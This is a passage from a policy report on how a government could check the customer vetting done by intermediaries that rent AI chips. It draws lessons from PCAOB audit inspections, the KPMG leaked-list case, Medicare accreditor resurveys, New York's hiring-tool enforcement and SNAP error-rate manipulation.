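| Code number of the analyst | One analyst who approves nearly everyone that others refused | Sign with a colleague's code |

A rough description of the customer, such as a size band and the number of companies between it and its final owner, would help the regulator compare similar customers. These details are more sensitive because few companies rent chips on a very large scale, so a size band and a country might identify one. The regulator could use wide bands and leave out the largest customers, whose files it may want to recheck anyway.

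Invented figures are easier to catch if the regulator can compare them with other records. An intermediary that claims to spend six hours on each of 10,000 customers needs 60,000 hours, or about 34 full-time analysts. If its payroll lists only ten, the claimed hours are false. Records the intermediary doesn't control are better still. The regulator could ask the operator of a company register how many ownership extracts the intermediary requested. If it requested 3,000 extracts for 10,000 customers, it probably skipped most of the ownership checks.

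A corrupt intermediary can do the work properly, log the hours and extracts honestly, and then write "yes" for a customer it knows should fail, and these fields can't expose that. A firm that learns which patterns prompt a recheck can also avoid them. The regulator should therefore use the fields to choose only some of the files it rechecks and draw the rest at random.

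## The record of public inspection of audit firms

A regulator can use statistics to choose which files to open, but somebody still has to read them and judge whether the conclusion was justified. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has done this for audits of listed companies for more than 20 years. Its inspectors read the auditor's working papers and decide whether the evidence was good enough to support the signature, without repeating the audit. In 2025 they inspected 143 audit firms and examined parts of 780 audits, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

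### From peer review to public inspectors

For decades, American audit firms supervised one another through peer review, in which one firm examined another's procedures and reported on them. Around the time the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, a peer review by Deloitte found that Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had sound quality controls.

Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB as a nonprofit corporation. Listed companies and brokerage firms fund it through a compulsory fee, so its inspectors do not need the goodwill of the audit firms. The inspectors still depend on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, which appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

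### From selection to published report

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors choose which audits to review, partly by risk and partly at random, and the firm has no say. They then read the working papers for the riskier parts of each audit and interview the people who did the work.

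The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors reviewed 64 of the firm's audits. They chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random. A team that studies particular topics, such as work sent to offshore service centers, chose the other four. Inspectors examined revenue, which is easy to misstate and important to investors, in 51 of the 64 audits.

If inspectors suspect a problem, they discuss it with the firm and may look at more documents. If they still suspect it, they send a written comment form, and the firm can reply in writing. The staff then decides whether the matter belongs in the report.

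George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, describes the later stages of an inspection in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an essay on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board. After the board issues the final version, the firm has up to 30 days to ask the SEC to review the findings before they become public.

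Part I.A of the published report lists audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. Part I.B covers other breaches of the auditing rules, and Part I.C covers possible breaches of the independence rules. The report on Deloitte, for example, describes the audit of a consumer-goods company called "Issuer A". The auditors had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices the company used to record some of its revenue, and they had checked too small a sample in one business unit.

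The PCAOB withholds the names of audited companies from its public inspection reports, and leaves out a company's industry if naming it would identify the company. An inspector of compute intermediaries could publish similar reports, but would have to remove more detail because few customers rent chips at the largest scale.

Criticisms of a firm's quality-control system go in Part II of the inspection report, which stays secret if the firm fixes the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months. In March 2026, the PCAOB (2026) published more of one firm's earlier report because the firm had missed this deadline. The delay gives firms a reason to fix the problems, but for a year clients may rely on a firm without knowing about weaknesses the regulator has found.

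The comment forms, the firm's replies and any appeal to the board or the SEC are confidential by law. A firm may show them to its clients' audit committees, but the public normally sees only the findings that remain after this process.

### What inspectors can learn from the file

A Part I.A deficiency means that the auditor signed without strong enough evidence, though the accounts may still be right. Inspectors often can't tell whether they are, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the company has published, and have no direct access to the company's management or books. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), a statement from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's association, notes that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts.

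For a compute intermediary, this kind of inspection would mostly detect carelessness. It would fail a file that lacked an ownership chart, even if the customer was eligible, and could pass one that contained a skillfully forged shareholder register. A corrupt intermediary could pass inspection just by keeping its favored clients' files in good order.

Inspection still has advantages over a backcheck because it doesn't disturb the customer and can identify the step the intermediary skipped. But both methods show the customer's papers to a second reader.

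### Deficiency rates since 2020

Companies audited by the "Big Four" (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) make up about 80 percent of the value of the US stock market. The four firms' combined Part I.A deficiency rate was 12 percent in 2020, 16 percent in 2021 and 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. It then fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025.

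The next table shows the results for the six largest firms, taken from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) and *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Accounting Today).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21 percent (12 of 56) | 14 percent (9 of 63) | 5 percent (3 of 64) |
| Ernst & Young | 37 percent (22 of 59) | 28 percent (18 of 64) | 5 percent (3 of 64) |
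| KPMG | 26 percent (15 of 58) | 20 percent (13 of 64) | 13 percent (8 of 64) |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18 percent (10 of 57) | 16 percent (10 of 64) | 9 percent (6 of 64) |
| BDO | 86 percent (25 of 29) | 60 percent (18 of 30) | 34 percent (10 of 29) |
| Grant Thornton | 54 percent (15 of 28) | 48 percent (13 of 27) | 33 percent (9 of 27) |

Inspectors chose most of the audits behind these percentages because they expected problems, so the rate among all of a firm's audits is probably lower. None of the 24 Deloitte audits that inspectors picked at random in 2024 and 2025 had a Part I.A deficiency. Because that sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the deficiency rate across all of Deloitte's audits still runs from zero to 14 percent.

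Auditors of brokerage firms do much worse. The PCAOB inspects them under a separate program. In 2025 it faulted 66 percent of the audits it selected, down from more than 75 percent in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports that the 2025 inspections covered 103 audits by 61 firms. The program has been "interim" since 2011, and the board did not propose a permanent one until November 19, 2026, according to the PCAOB's *All Auditor Updates* (2026).

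### The fall to 8 percent

The PCAOB published the 2025 results for the six largest firms on August 13, 2026. The firms credited their own work, with Ernst & Young telling Ho and Flook that its results were a "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and Deloitte mentioning its use of AI. The Center for Audit Quality saw "meaningful progress" on problems found in earlier inspections but warned that results may not be comparable from year to year.

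Kramer suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. Since early 2025, the SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. One large law firm told its clients there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings. The board brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51 the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

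Chance is unlikely to explain the Big Four's improvement. Kramer puts the odds that it did at 1 in 14,000, and at 1 in 6,000 for Ernst & Young alone. The second figure is somewhat too low because Kramer picked the firm with the largest fall, but multiplying it by four to allow for the choice among four firms still gives only 1 in 1,500. But Kramer treats the audits as random draws in both calculations. If inspectors chose less risky audits in 2025, the rate could have fallen sharply without better audits or more lenient inspectors.

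The published rate is the product of three numbers:

share of selected audits that are deficient × share of those that inspectors detect × share of detected cases that reach the published report

The public sees only the percentage of selected audits that are reported as deficient. Suppose 30 percent of the selected audits were deficient in 2024 and two-thirds of those ended up in a report. The published rate would be 20 percent. A rate of 8 percent the next year could mean either that only 12 percent were deficient and two-thirds of those were still reported, or that 30 percent were still deficient and only about a quarter of those were reported.

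Kramer's most specific evidence concerns the last of the three numbers. In 2025, all four firms' reports had the same date. In 2026, Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated May 21, PricewaterhouseCoopers' June 12 and Ernst & Young's July 22. Kramer thinks that firms may have persuaded the board or, less likely, the SEC to remove findings. The PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young, and Kramer could not find out whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm. Kramer admits that the theory is "one speculation on top of another", but thinks it even more speculative to believe that all four firms improved so much at once.

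The dates are suggestive but weak evidence. Deloitte's report was among the first, and its deficiency rate was as low as Ernst & Young's. The fall also started before the new board arrived. The new chair took office in February 2026, but George Botic, then acting chair, had said in September 2025 that early results for the six largest firms showed fewer flaws than in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). The findings could still have been changed later, or inspectors could have become more cautious in 2025 after the SEC forced out the previous chair.

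Kramer calculates that the rate would have been 17 percent if the trend since 2022 had continued, or 14 percent if the trend started in 2023. Both starting points are at the peak of the series. The reported 8 percent looks less strange beside 2020, when the rate was 12 percent and Deloitte's was 4 percent. The disagreement is also over only 16 to 24 audits. For 256 reviews, Kramer's trend lines give 36 to 44 deficient audits, and the PCAOB reported 20. A few changed judgments at each firm about whether evidence was "sufficient" would account for the difference.

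Results for other firms, which Jha reports from a PCAOB staff update in October 2026, allow a comparison that was not available in August.

| Firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four, United States | 20 percent | 8 percent |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52 percent | 18 percent |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | 53 percent | 32 percent |
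| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24 percent | 26 percent |
| Non-US firms outside the global networks | 76 percent | 58 percent |
| All firms | 38 percent | 23 percent |

The rate for the small US firms fell by even more, which suggests that the board did not favor only the largest and most influential firms. But the small firms' results are also hard to reconcile with the Big Four's explanation, because small firms do not have a billion dollars to invest. Those inspected every year had also not improved noticeably between 2023 and 2024, when the PCAOB put their rate at 53 and then 52 percent. Since firms with such different budgets all improved in the same year, a change in how American inspectors select or judge audits becomes more plausible. A change in which firms belong to the small-firm group could also explain part of the fall.

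In October, the regulator's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, told Jha's publication that the board was still "working to identify the factors that produced these results". Its staff had suggested some causes for the smaller improvement in 2024, including more face-to-face work, better training and closer supervision, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Spotlight on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

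If a government reported that the share of unsupported passes at its compute intermediaries had fallen from 20 to 8 percent, legislators would have the same trouble telling whether this was good news. The government could make the figure easier to interpret, without exposing any customer, by publishing how many findings inspectors first proposed and how many were dropped at each later stage. It could also report results for randomly selected cases separately, since changes in how inspectors judge risk don't affect which of these cases are chosen. It could test whether inspectors had become less strict by mixing old files with known faults in with the new ones.

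Kramer suggests two ways to learn more about the Big Four. Their clients' audit committees can ask to see the draft findings, and Congress can demand the records, because the secrecy rules probably do not apply to Congress.

### Inspecting systems instead of files

The PCAOB plans to change its method, which will make its future rates even harder to compare with past ones. Logothetis says the board now reviews a "non-statistical sample" of audits and infers from it how well the whole firm works, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. Under the new approach, inspectors would mainly examine the firm's quality-control system and use individual audits to corroborate what they find. The board says in slides labeled for discussion only that it will keep the audit reviews required by law.

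There is a good case for inspecting a firm's training and procedures. A firm that fixes 64 faulty audits but keeps the habits that caused them will produce more, and an inspector who finds a bad training program can prevent errors in audits that nobody will review. But written procedures are easier to improve than daily work. In the covert tests of company-formation firms, official grades for a country's rules did little to predict how its firms treated a suspicious customer. If the board reads more manuals and fewer working papers, its inspections could likewise reveal little about how firms conduct their audits.

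Logothetis also wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to find the riskiest clients, and says this could lead to more inspections of individual audits, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). The firm knows its clients best, so its assessments should be useful, but they would also give it some influence over which audits are inspected. An intermediary that had sold a customer a passing result would presumably rate that customer as low-risk.

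### Research on the effect of inspection

Researchers can avoid relying on the PCAOB's own rates by studying how auditors and investors behave when inspection begins. Foreign companies listed in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments, for many years including China's, did not let PCAOB inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not.

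Auditors open to inspection were more likely than auditors that were not to warn that a client might not survive the next year. They also reported more serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups before the PCAOB began inspecting. The association held in countries with and without a local audit regulator.

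The study was not a randomized trial, and governments that block inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect audits. The result is still encouraging for customer vetting, because an auditor who warns about a client, like an intermediary who refuses a customer, displeases the party that pays. But some of the additional warnings may have come from auditors who were only protecting themselves, just as a nervous intermediary might refuse harmless customers.

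Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured whether investors trusted audited accounts more. Their method rests on the idea that a share price reacts more strongly to earnings news that investors believe. For each company, they related the unusual movement in its share price over three days to the surprise in its earnings:

price movement = a + b × (actual earnings − analysts' forecast)

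The number b, called the earnings response coefficient, rose by almost 20 percent for companies whose auditors came under PCAOB inspection. An earnings surprise that used to move a share price by 5 percent would now move it by nearly 6 percent.

Much else changed in the early 2000s, so the choice of comparison group matters a great deal. For large auditors, Gipper and colleagues used foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB did not yet inspect. The PCAOB took three years to reach all the small auditors, so for these they compared auditors already inspected with those still waiting. Both comparisons showed an increase. It was not concentrated among Arthur Andersen's former clients, as a simple recovery from the Enron scandal would suggest, and it was stronger among companies exempt from the new law's requirement for an audit of internal controls.

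Two of the three researchers had held positions at the PCAOB, although it did not fund the study. A more basic limitation is that the coefficient measures what investors believe, and they could have trusted the accounts more because inspectors had arrived, whether or not the audits had improved. No comparable measure exists for compute customers, because no market price moves when an intermediary finds one compliant.

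Some of the benefit came from auditors who left. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 law. By several measures, they were worse than those who stayed. Their former clients were more likely to get a warning from the next auditor that the company might not survive. The law imposed other burdens too, so inspection was not the only reason to leave. If public inspection had the same effect on vetting firms, some lax ones would quit before being inspected, but customers would have fewer firms to choose from.

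DeFond and Lennox (2017) studied audits of internal controls, the safeguards that companies use to keep errors out of their accounts. When inspectors found more faults in an auditor's work on controls, the auditor afterward gave more negative opinions to clients whose accounts did contain errors. Audit fees also rose. Because the additional negative opinions went to companies with actual errors, it is less likely that the auditors were merely protecting themselves.

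These studies measure the effect of introducing inspections, or of inspectors finding faults. They do not establish how strict inspectors must remain for the benefit to last, which is the issue in the dispute over the 2025 results.

### The stolen inspection list

Inspection is a fair test only if the firm does not know which files the inspectors will read. Three years in a row, KPMG learned in advance which files they would read. KPMG admitted the facts set out in a June 2019 SEC order and agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on training exams.

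KPMG had done badly in earlier inspections, and it recruited from the PCAOB's staff. In 2015, an inspector leaving to become a partner at the firm took confidential documents, including the list of KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. A second PCAOB employee followed. A third, who hoped for a job at KPMG, passed on the lists for 2016 and 2017.

The 2016 list was the most useful because it arrived early. The auditors had already signed their opinions on several banks, but at that time they had 45 days after releasing an opinion to finish assembling their working papers. Senior staff had colleagues review these audits again before the files closed. They could add missing explanations and, according to federal prosecutors, in some cases do work that the auditors should have done before signing. In early 2017 someone inside the firm reported the leak. KPMG informed the authorities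 and dismissed six people, including the head of its US audit practice.

A leak like this can make the published rate meaningless. Suppose a firm performs 1,000 audits, of which 200 are deficient, and inspectors choose 64. If the firm has the list and repairs every deficient file on it, about 13 in all, the inspectors will report a deficiency rate of zero while about 187 deficient audits remain.

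The case is also some evidence that firms take inspection seriously, because these people risked their careers to do well in it. The PCAOB can impose penalties, but the published results alone would give a large firm reason to worry, since clients and competitors read them.

Sealing the files before the regulator draws the list of audits to inspect would make a stolen list much less useful. If KPMG had sent the PCAOB a hash of each bank's working papers on the day it signed the opinion, inspectors could have seen that the files had changed. A shorter deadline for completing the files also helps, and a standard that the PCAOB adopted in 2024 cuts it from 45 days to 14. The regulator should draw the list as late as possible, show it to very few people and make inspectors wait before joining a firm they have inspected. A strict waiting period may make it harder to hire good inspectors.

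Even without a leak, a firm can predict some of the audits that will be inspected. Inspectors choose most audits by risk, so a firm that knows which clients are large, complicated or in trouble can work out which audits are likely to be chosen. According to the prosecutors, KPMG had also hired a data-analytics company to forecast the selections. An intermediary could do the same, which is a reason to keep some random selections even when they find nothing serious, as with the 24 at Deloitte.

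## Doing the check again: what second looks have found

An inspector who reads working papers can judge only what the auditor put in them. Suppose a customer gives an intermediary an ownership chart that names three founders in Singapore. The intermediary files the chart, confirms that none of the founders is on a blacklist and signs off on the customer. An inspector would find every required document and sensible reasoning. Someone who repeated the check would get the list of shareholders from the company register, and might learn that the founders sold the company to a blacklisted firm a year ago.

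The backchecks in Gujarat repeated earlier checks of chimneys. American governments have also repeated checks of hospitals, hiring software and food aid. They found many apparent errors, but it was often unclear who had made them.

### Repeat surveys of accredited hospitals

Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older and disabled people, pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety conditions. A hospital can have a state agency inspect it or pay a private accreditor to do so. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the program, accepts the accreditor's approval in place of a state inspection. In 2019, 82 percent of participating hospitals qualified through an accreditor. Because hospitals pay their accreditors, the accreditors have a reason to be lenient. Some have also sold consulting, including mock inspections, to the facilities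 they accredit, according to CMS (2026).

For decades, CMS had state inspectors repeat some of the accreditors' work. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) describes the method and gives the last results from before the pandemic stopped the surveys in March 2020. CMS chose a sample from the monthly visit schedules that each accreditor sent it, taking account of the accreditor's size and a budgeted target for each state. State inspectors then surveyed the whole facility within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. In fiscal year 2019, they resurveyed 99 of 3,332 accredited hospitals.

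CMS counted only serious deficiencies, roughly those that substantially limit a facility's ability to give adequate care, and calculated

disparity rate = surveys in which the accreditor missed at least one serious deficiency / all repeat surveys

CMS did not count a problem as missed if the accreditor had noted it but rated it minor. The table shows the results for 2019, the last full year.

| Type of facility | Repeat surveys | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate | Missed, as a share of facilities with a serious deficiency |
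|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42 percent | 88 percent |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45 percent | 75 percent |
| Critical access (small rural) hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46 percent | 86 percent |
| Outpatient surgery centers | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34 percent | 88 percent |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19 percent | 100 percent |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8 percent | 88 percent |

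CMS does not use the last column, but it changes how the accreditors compare. The disparity rate divides by all the surveys, including those where the state found no serious deficiency. Accreditors of home health agencies have a low rate mainly because state inspectors found few serious deficiencies there, which CMS attributes to there being no building to inspect. When inspectors did find one, the accreditors had been no better at catching it than they were at hospitals.

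This formula would be even more misleading for compute customers. If 50 of an intermediary's 10,000 customers should fail and the intermediary passes all 50, its disparity rate is only 0.5 percent.

The rates for individual hospital accreditors rest on small samples, and CMS doesn't publish a rate based on fewer than five surveys.

| Hospital accreditor | 2019 | October 2019 to March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
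| The Joint Commission | 42 percent (37 of 88) | 38 percent (10 of 26) |
| DNV | 43 percent (3 of 7) | 67 percent (6 of 9) |
| ACHC | no rate (3 surveys) | no rate (2 surveys) |
| CIHQ | no rate (1 survey) | no rate (3 surveys) |

DNV's 67 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of 30 to 93 percent, so it does not show that DNV was worse than the Joint Commission. A small sample can make the rate too low as easily as too high. CMS suggests that small samples tend to produce higher rates, and gives the example of an accreditor missing deficiencies at 12 of 38 facilities instead of 12 of 77. But half as many surveys would normally uncover about half as many misses.

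### Changed hospitals and strict inspectors

Most commenters on CMS's proposal to keep the repeat surveys asked the agency to phase them out or drop them, according to CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026). One objection was that a hospital can change between the two visits.

Such changes can raise or lower the rate. If a hospital gets worse after the accreditor leaves, the accreditor takes the blame for a problem that did not exist during its visit. If the hospital fixes a problem the accreditor missed, the state inspectors never see it and the accreditor looks better than it should.

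Across the 139 hospital surveys of 2019 and early 2020, accreditors missed a serious problem with the building or its fire safety at 27 percent of hospitals. The items they missed most often included fire and smoke barriers and sprinklers. Somebody can block an exit in an afternoon, but a defective fire barrier has probably been there for more than two months, so timing is unlikely to explain most of these misses.

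The formula is also harsh on accreditors of large hospitals, because one missed deficiency makes the whole survey count against them. If a hospital has three serious deficiencies and a competent accreditor has an independent 80 percent chance of finding each, the accreditor has a 49 percent chance of missing at least one. Two competent state teams could easily differ that much. GAO recommended in 2004 that CMS change how it measured the disparity.

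CMS says that some accreditors gave facilities advance notice of surveys or let them choose periods when no survey would take place. An accreditor that does this may honestly report what it saw and still miss how the facility runs on an ordinary day.

### Watching accreditors at work

The rule that CMS published in June 2026 ends the repeat surveys. From June 16, 2027, observers will instead accompany accreditors on their visits and calculate

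process disparity rate = (conditions the accreditor should have examined − conditions it did examine) / conditions it should have examined

The new rate measures the share of conditions an accreditor skipped, so an accreditor that examines 75 of 100 scores 25 percent. In an early pilot, the average was 10 percent over 11 hospital surveys. That is lower than the 42 percent disparity in the earlier repeat surveys, but it doesn't show that accreditors improved, because the new rate doesn't count problems they missed in the conditions they examined, such as a broken sprinkler.

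Observation can show why an accreditor misses problems. In the pilot, observers saw some accreditors stick to a timetable even when a problem needed more investigation. Others may have accepted a verbal assurance without looking at documents. Observation also spares hospitals a second full survey.

People may work more carefully when someone is watching. CMS worried that accreditors would send their best teams to the surveys it observed. It found no sign of this in the pilot, but ordinary staff can also make more effort for a day. CMS wants the visits to be unannounced, but in the pilot it had to tell accreditors in advance so that the two teams could arrive together, and it has not yet solved this problem. One accreditor also complained that observers marked it down for not using their preferred methods, even where no rule required them.

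An observer at a vetting firm could similarly notice an analyst skipping the check of the company register. But the observer would also see the customer's papers, and would be no better than the analyst at spotting a good forgery.

### New York's second look at hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit of each tool every year and to notify candidates. The State Comptroller's office examined how well the city enforced this law between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

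RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the city's enforcement agency had missed, while the agency had found one. The auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticized inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

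Some of the 17 possible violations may turn out not to be real, and one company can account for several. Even so, honest disagreement probably doesn't explain the gap. If the two agencies had only read unclear cases differently, the city should sometimes have been stricter.

The second look was also limited, because the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a summary from the Comptroller's office that the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Any reviewer has little to find when an employer does not disclose its use. Both intermediaries face the same difficulty when a customer conceals its real owner, unless the second one looks somewhere the first did not.

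### Food-aid reviewers who removed errors

The US food-aid program SNAP, formerly called food stamps, has two rounds of repeat checks. Each year, state reviewers check about 50,000 cases to see whether the household was eligible and got the right amount. Federal reviewers then repeat about half of those checks, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Quality Control*. The results are used to calculate each state's error rate. From 2004, states with good rates earned more than $220 million in bonuses and those with bad rates received almost $27 million in penalties.

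The states were therefore grading themselves, and in 2015 the USDA Office of Inspector General found that they had abused this. It examined eight states, seven of which had hired consultants to help lower their error rates. The consultants trained reviewers to try to explain errors away. If a household had received too much, the reviewer might average its income over more months, or ask about unreported prescription costs, until the overpayment shrank. Reviewers did not make the same effort with cases that looked correct.

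Committees of state staff reviewed the remaining errors before the federal reviewers saw the results. One state sent 53 cases to its committee and reduced or removed the error in 16. This lowered its reported error rate from 3.45 to 2.91 percent.

In the seven states that hired consultants, the reported SNAP error rate fell by an average of 55 percent from the year before hiring to the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38 to 1.11 percent. Its consultants' pay depended on the state winning a federal bonus, according to Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA*.

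The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which runs SNAP, objected that the Inspector General had not documented other possible reasons for the fall, such as better training. The Inspector General accepted that other factors may have contributed but found no evidence that they caused such sudden drops. The agency later examined the states' methods itself and concluded that the error rates contained "unacceptable bias", according to its *SNAP QC Update*.

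Federal reviewers had repeated thousands of these cases without stopping the practice. In ten years, the agency had fully reviewed the checking process in only three of the eight states. USDA Food and Nutrition Service policy now allows a state committee to discuss a case only after the state has submitted its result. Federal regulations in the eCFR also give federal reviewers a right to complete access to the state's records. A compute regulator could easily copy the restriction on committee discussions, but complete access to records would defeat the purpose of using an intermediary.

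### How often honest reviewers disagree

To interpret a disagreement between an intermediary and a second reviewer, the regulator needs to know how often two careful reviewers disagree. It can find out by giving the same cases to two trusted teams that have no customers of their own and do not talk to each other. If the teams disagree on 5 percent of the cases and an intermediary disagrees with each team on 20 percent, the extra 15 percentage points need an explanation. CMS's disparity rate has no such baseline.

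The overall rate of disagreement can still hide a great deal, because most customers should pass. Suppose a careful second reviewer repeats all 10,000 checks made by each of the three intermediaries in the earlier example. Assume that the reviewer and the intermediaries each wrongly refuse 1 percent of eligible customers, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Original intermediary | Total disagreements | Passes that the second reviewer would refuse |
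|---|---|---|
| Careful | 206 | 103 |
| Lax | 234 | 135 |
| Corrupt | 210 | 107 |

Almost all of these disagreements involve harmless customers whom one of the two wrongly refused. The lax intermediary stands out a little more in the last column, but the difference would still be hard to see in a sample of a few hundred.

The regulator can tell careful intermediaries from lax ones much more clearly by choosing harder cases. It could assemble 200 cases, half of them ineligible, from invented customers, old cases of proven fraud and customers other firms have refused. A careful intermediary would pass about 10 that the second reviewer refused, and a lax one about 73. The corrupt intermediary would still look careful, unless the set happened to include one of its favored clients.

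The baseline measures only how consistent careful reviewers are. Their true error rate may be higher, because the same forgery can fool both reviewers.

### Repeating one customer check

The second reviewer should start with the customer's name, the registration number and the question the intermediary answered, but without the intermediary's file. A reviewer who starts from the file will tend to repeat the intermediary's steps.

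Suppose the customer is a company registered in Singapore. The reviewer orders a new extract from the company register and the history of changes, since the shareholders may have changed since the customer passed the check. The extract shows that a holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns 60 percent of the customer. Shareholder lists there are generally not public, so the reviewer asks the holding company's local agent for a certified copy. The copy shows that a company headquartered in Shanghai owns 80 percent of the holding company.

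Two honest reviewers could reach different verdicts. One multiplies the shares, gets 48 percent, and concludes that the Shanghai company owns less than half of the customer. The other reasons that the Shanghai company controls the customer through the holding company. The November 2026 export rule refers to the ultimate parent's headquarters, which favors the second reading. If reviewers often disagree about this, the regulator should write a clearer instruction before it punishes anyone.

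Next, the reviewer checks every owner and director against both today's blacklists and those in force on the date of the pass, because the government may have blacklisted someone since, as it did Megaspeed. One Chinese name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, so a strict search misses some of them and a loose one produces many false matches. A reviewer who uses the same search software as the intermediary will probably repeat its mistakes, so a different database is better.

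Finally, the reviewer asks who will use the chips and who pays for them, and looks for evidence other than the customer's word, such as the name on the bank account. This check could catch a company like Speedmatrix, which reportedly ran chips for Alibaba, even if it passed every ownership check.

The reviewer should open the intermediary's file only after recording its own verdict. It can then see why the two verdicts differ. The facts may have changed since the intermediary passed the customer, the customer may have given the two firms different documents, or the firms may have judged the same evidence differently. None of these proves that the intermediary was careless, but if the file contains no register extract, the intermediary skipped a step.

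### A blind second opinion

The government does not have to do any of this itself. It could have a second intermediary repeat the check, with the two working from offices that do not share information. The government would learn only whether the two agreed.

An independent assignment office would give each customer a case number and send a random share of the cases to a second intermediary, which would treat them as ordinary applications. With every case, the office would send an instruction, chosen by coin toss, to report either the firm's actual verdict or its opposite. Both firms would get the same instruction for a shared case. They would send their answers to a separate audit office, which would not know the instructions. The audit office could tell from matching answers that the firms agreed, but not whether they agreed on a yes or a no.

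Every case needs an instruction, including those that nobody will check again, so that the original intermediary can't tell which ones will go to a second firm. The licensing office still receives the plain yes or no. If it compared records with the audit office, it could work out the second verdict too, but it still wouldn't see the customer's papers.

A third intermediary could settle disagreements and require the firm that was wrong to correct its conclusion. It should also get a random sample of the cases on which the two firms agreed. In SNAP, reviewers looked harder only at cases that counted against them, and the reported error rate fell even though the underlying work had not improved.

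The government shouldn't pay firms for agreeing, because a second firm that passed everyone without looking would agree with a careful one in about 98.5 percent of cases. The government could instead pay a flat fee, mix in customers it knows should fail, and add a bonus for each disagreement that the third firm decides in the second firm's favor.

### Keeping the two firms from colluding

Random assignment makes collusion harder, because a corrupt intermediary does not know which firm to approach. Suppose that three of ten intermediaries would sell a pass, and one of them does. If the government repeats 20 percent of cases, the chance that a second firm exposes the sale is

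0.20 × 7/9 × 0.90 = 14 percent

where 7/9 is the chance that the second firm is honest and 0.90 is its chance of recognizing the false pass. To deter a $2 million sale, the penalty then has to exceed about $14.3 million, compared with $10 million if every repeated case exposed a false pass. With only two intermediaries in the market, each would know who was checking its work, and they could simply agree never to contradict each other.

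Both firms should also submit their verdicts before either can learn the other's, and neither should be able to change its verdict afterward. The government can watch for pairs of firms that disagree much less often than other pairs, since random assignment gives every pair a similar mix of customers.

Hiding the second check from the customer is harder. A front company that has bribed one intermediary will notice when another asks for the same papers, and can offer a second bribe. The second firm could avoid this by working from sealed copies of the original documents and from registers and databases that it searches itself. But then it could not ask the customer any questions, and asking who will use the chips may be what exposes the front. The government could have the second firm contact the customer only in randomly chosen cases and accept weaker checks in the rest.

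## Inspectors with clearance and confined access

A second vetting firm that repeats a check can learn everything the first one knew about the customer. If that is too much to ask, managed access can confine the reading to a few cleared inspectors, and the government that wants the answer receives only their findings. (Cryptographic proofs, which would confirm a claim without showing anybody the data, are a different route.)

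### Shrouds and random rooms

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another. The site may be a military base or a factory holding many secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors work for the treaty's organization in The Hague, and the treaty sets out how they negotiate access with the host.

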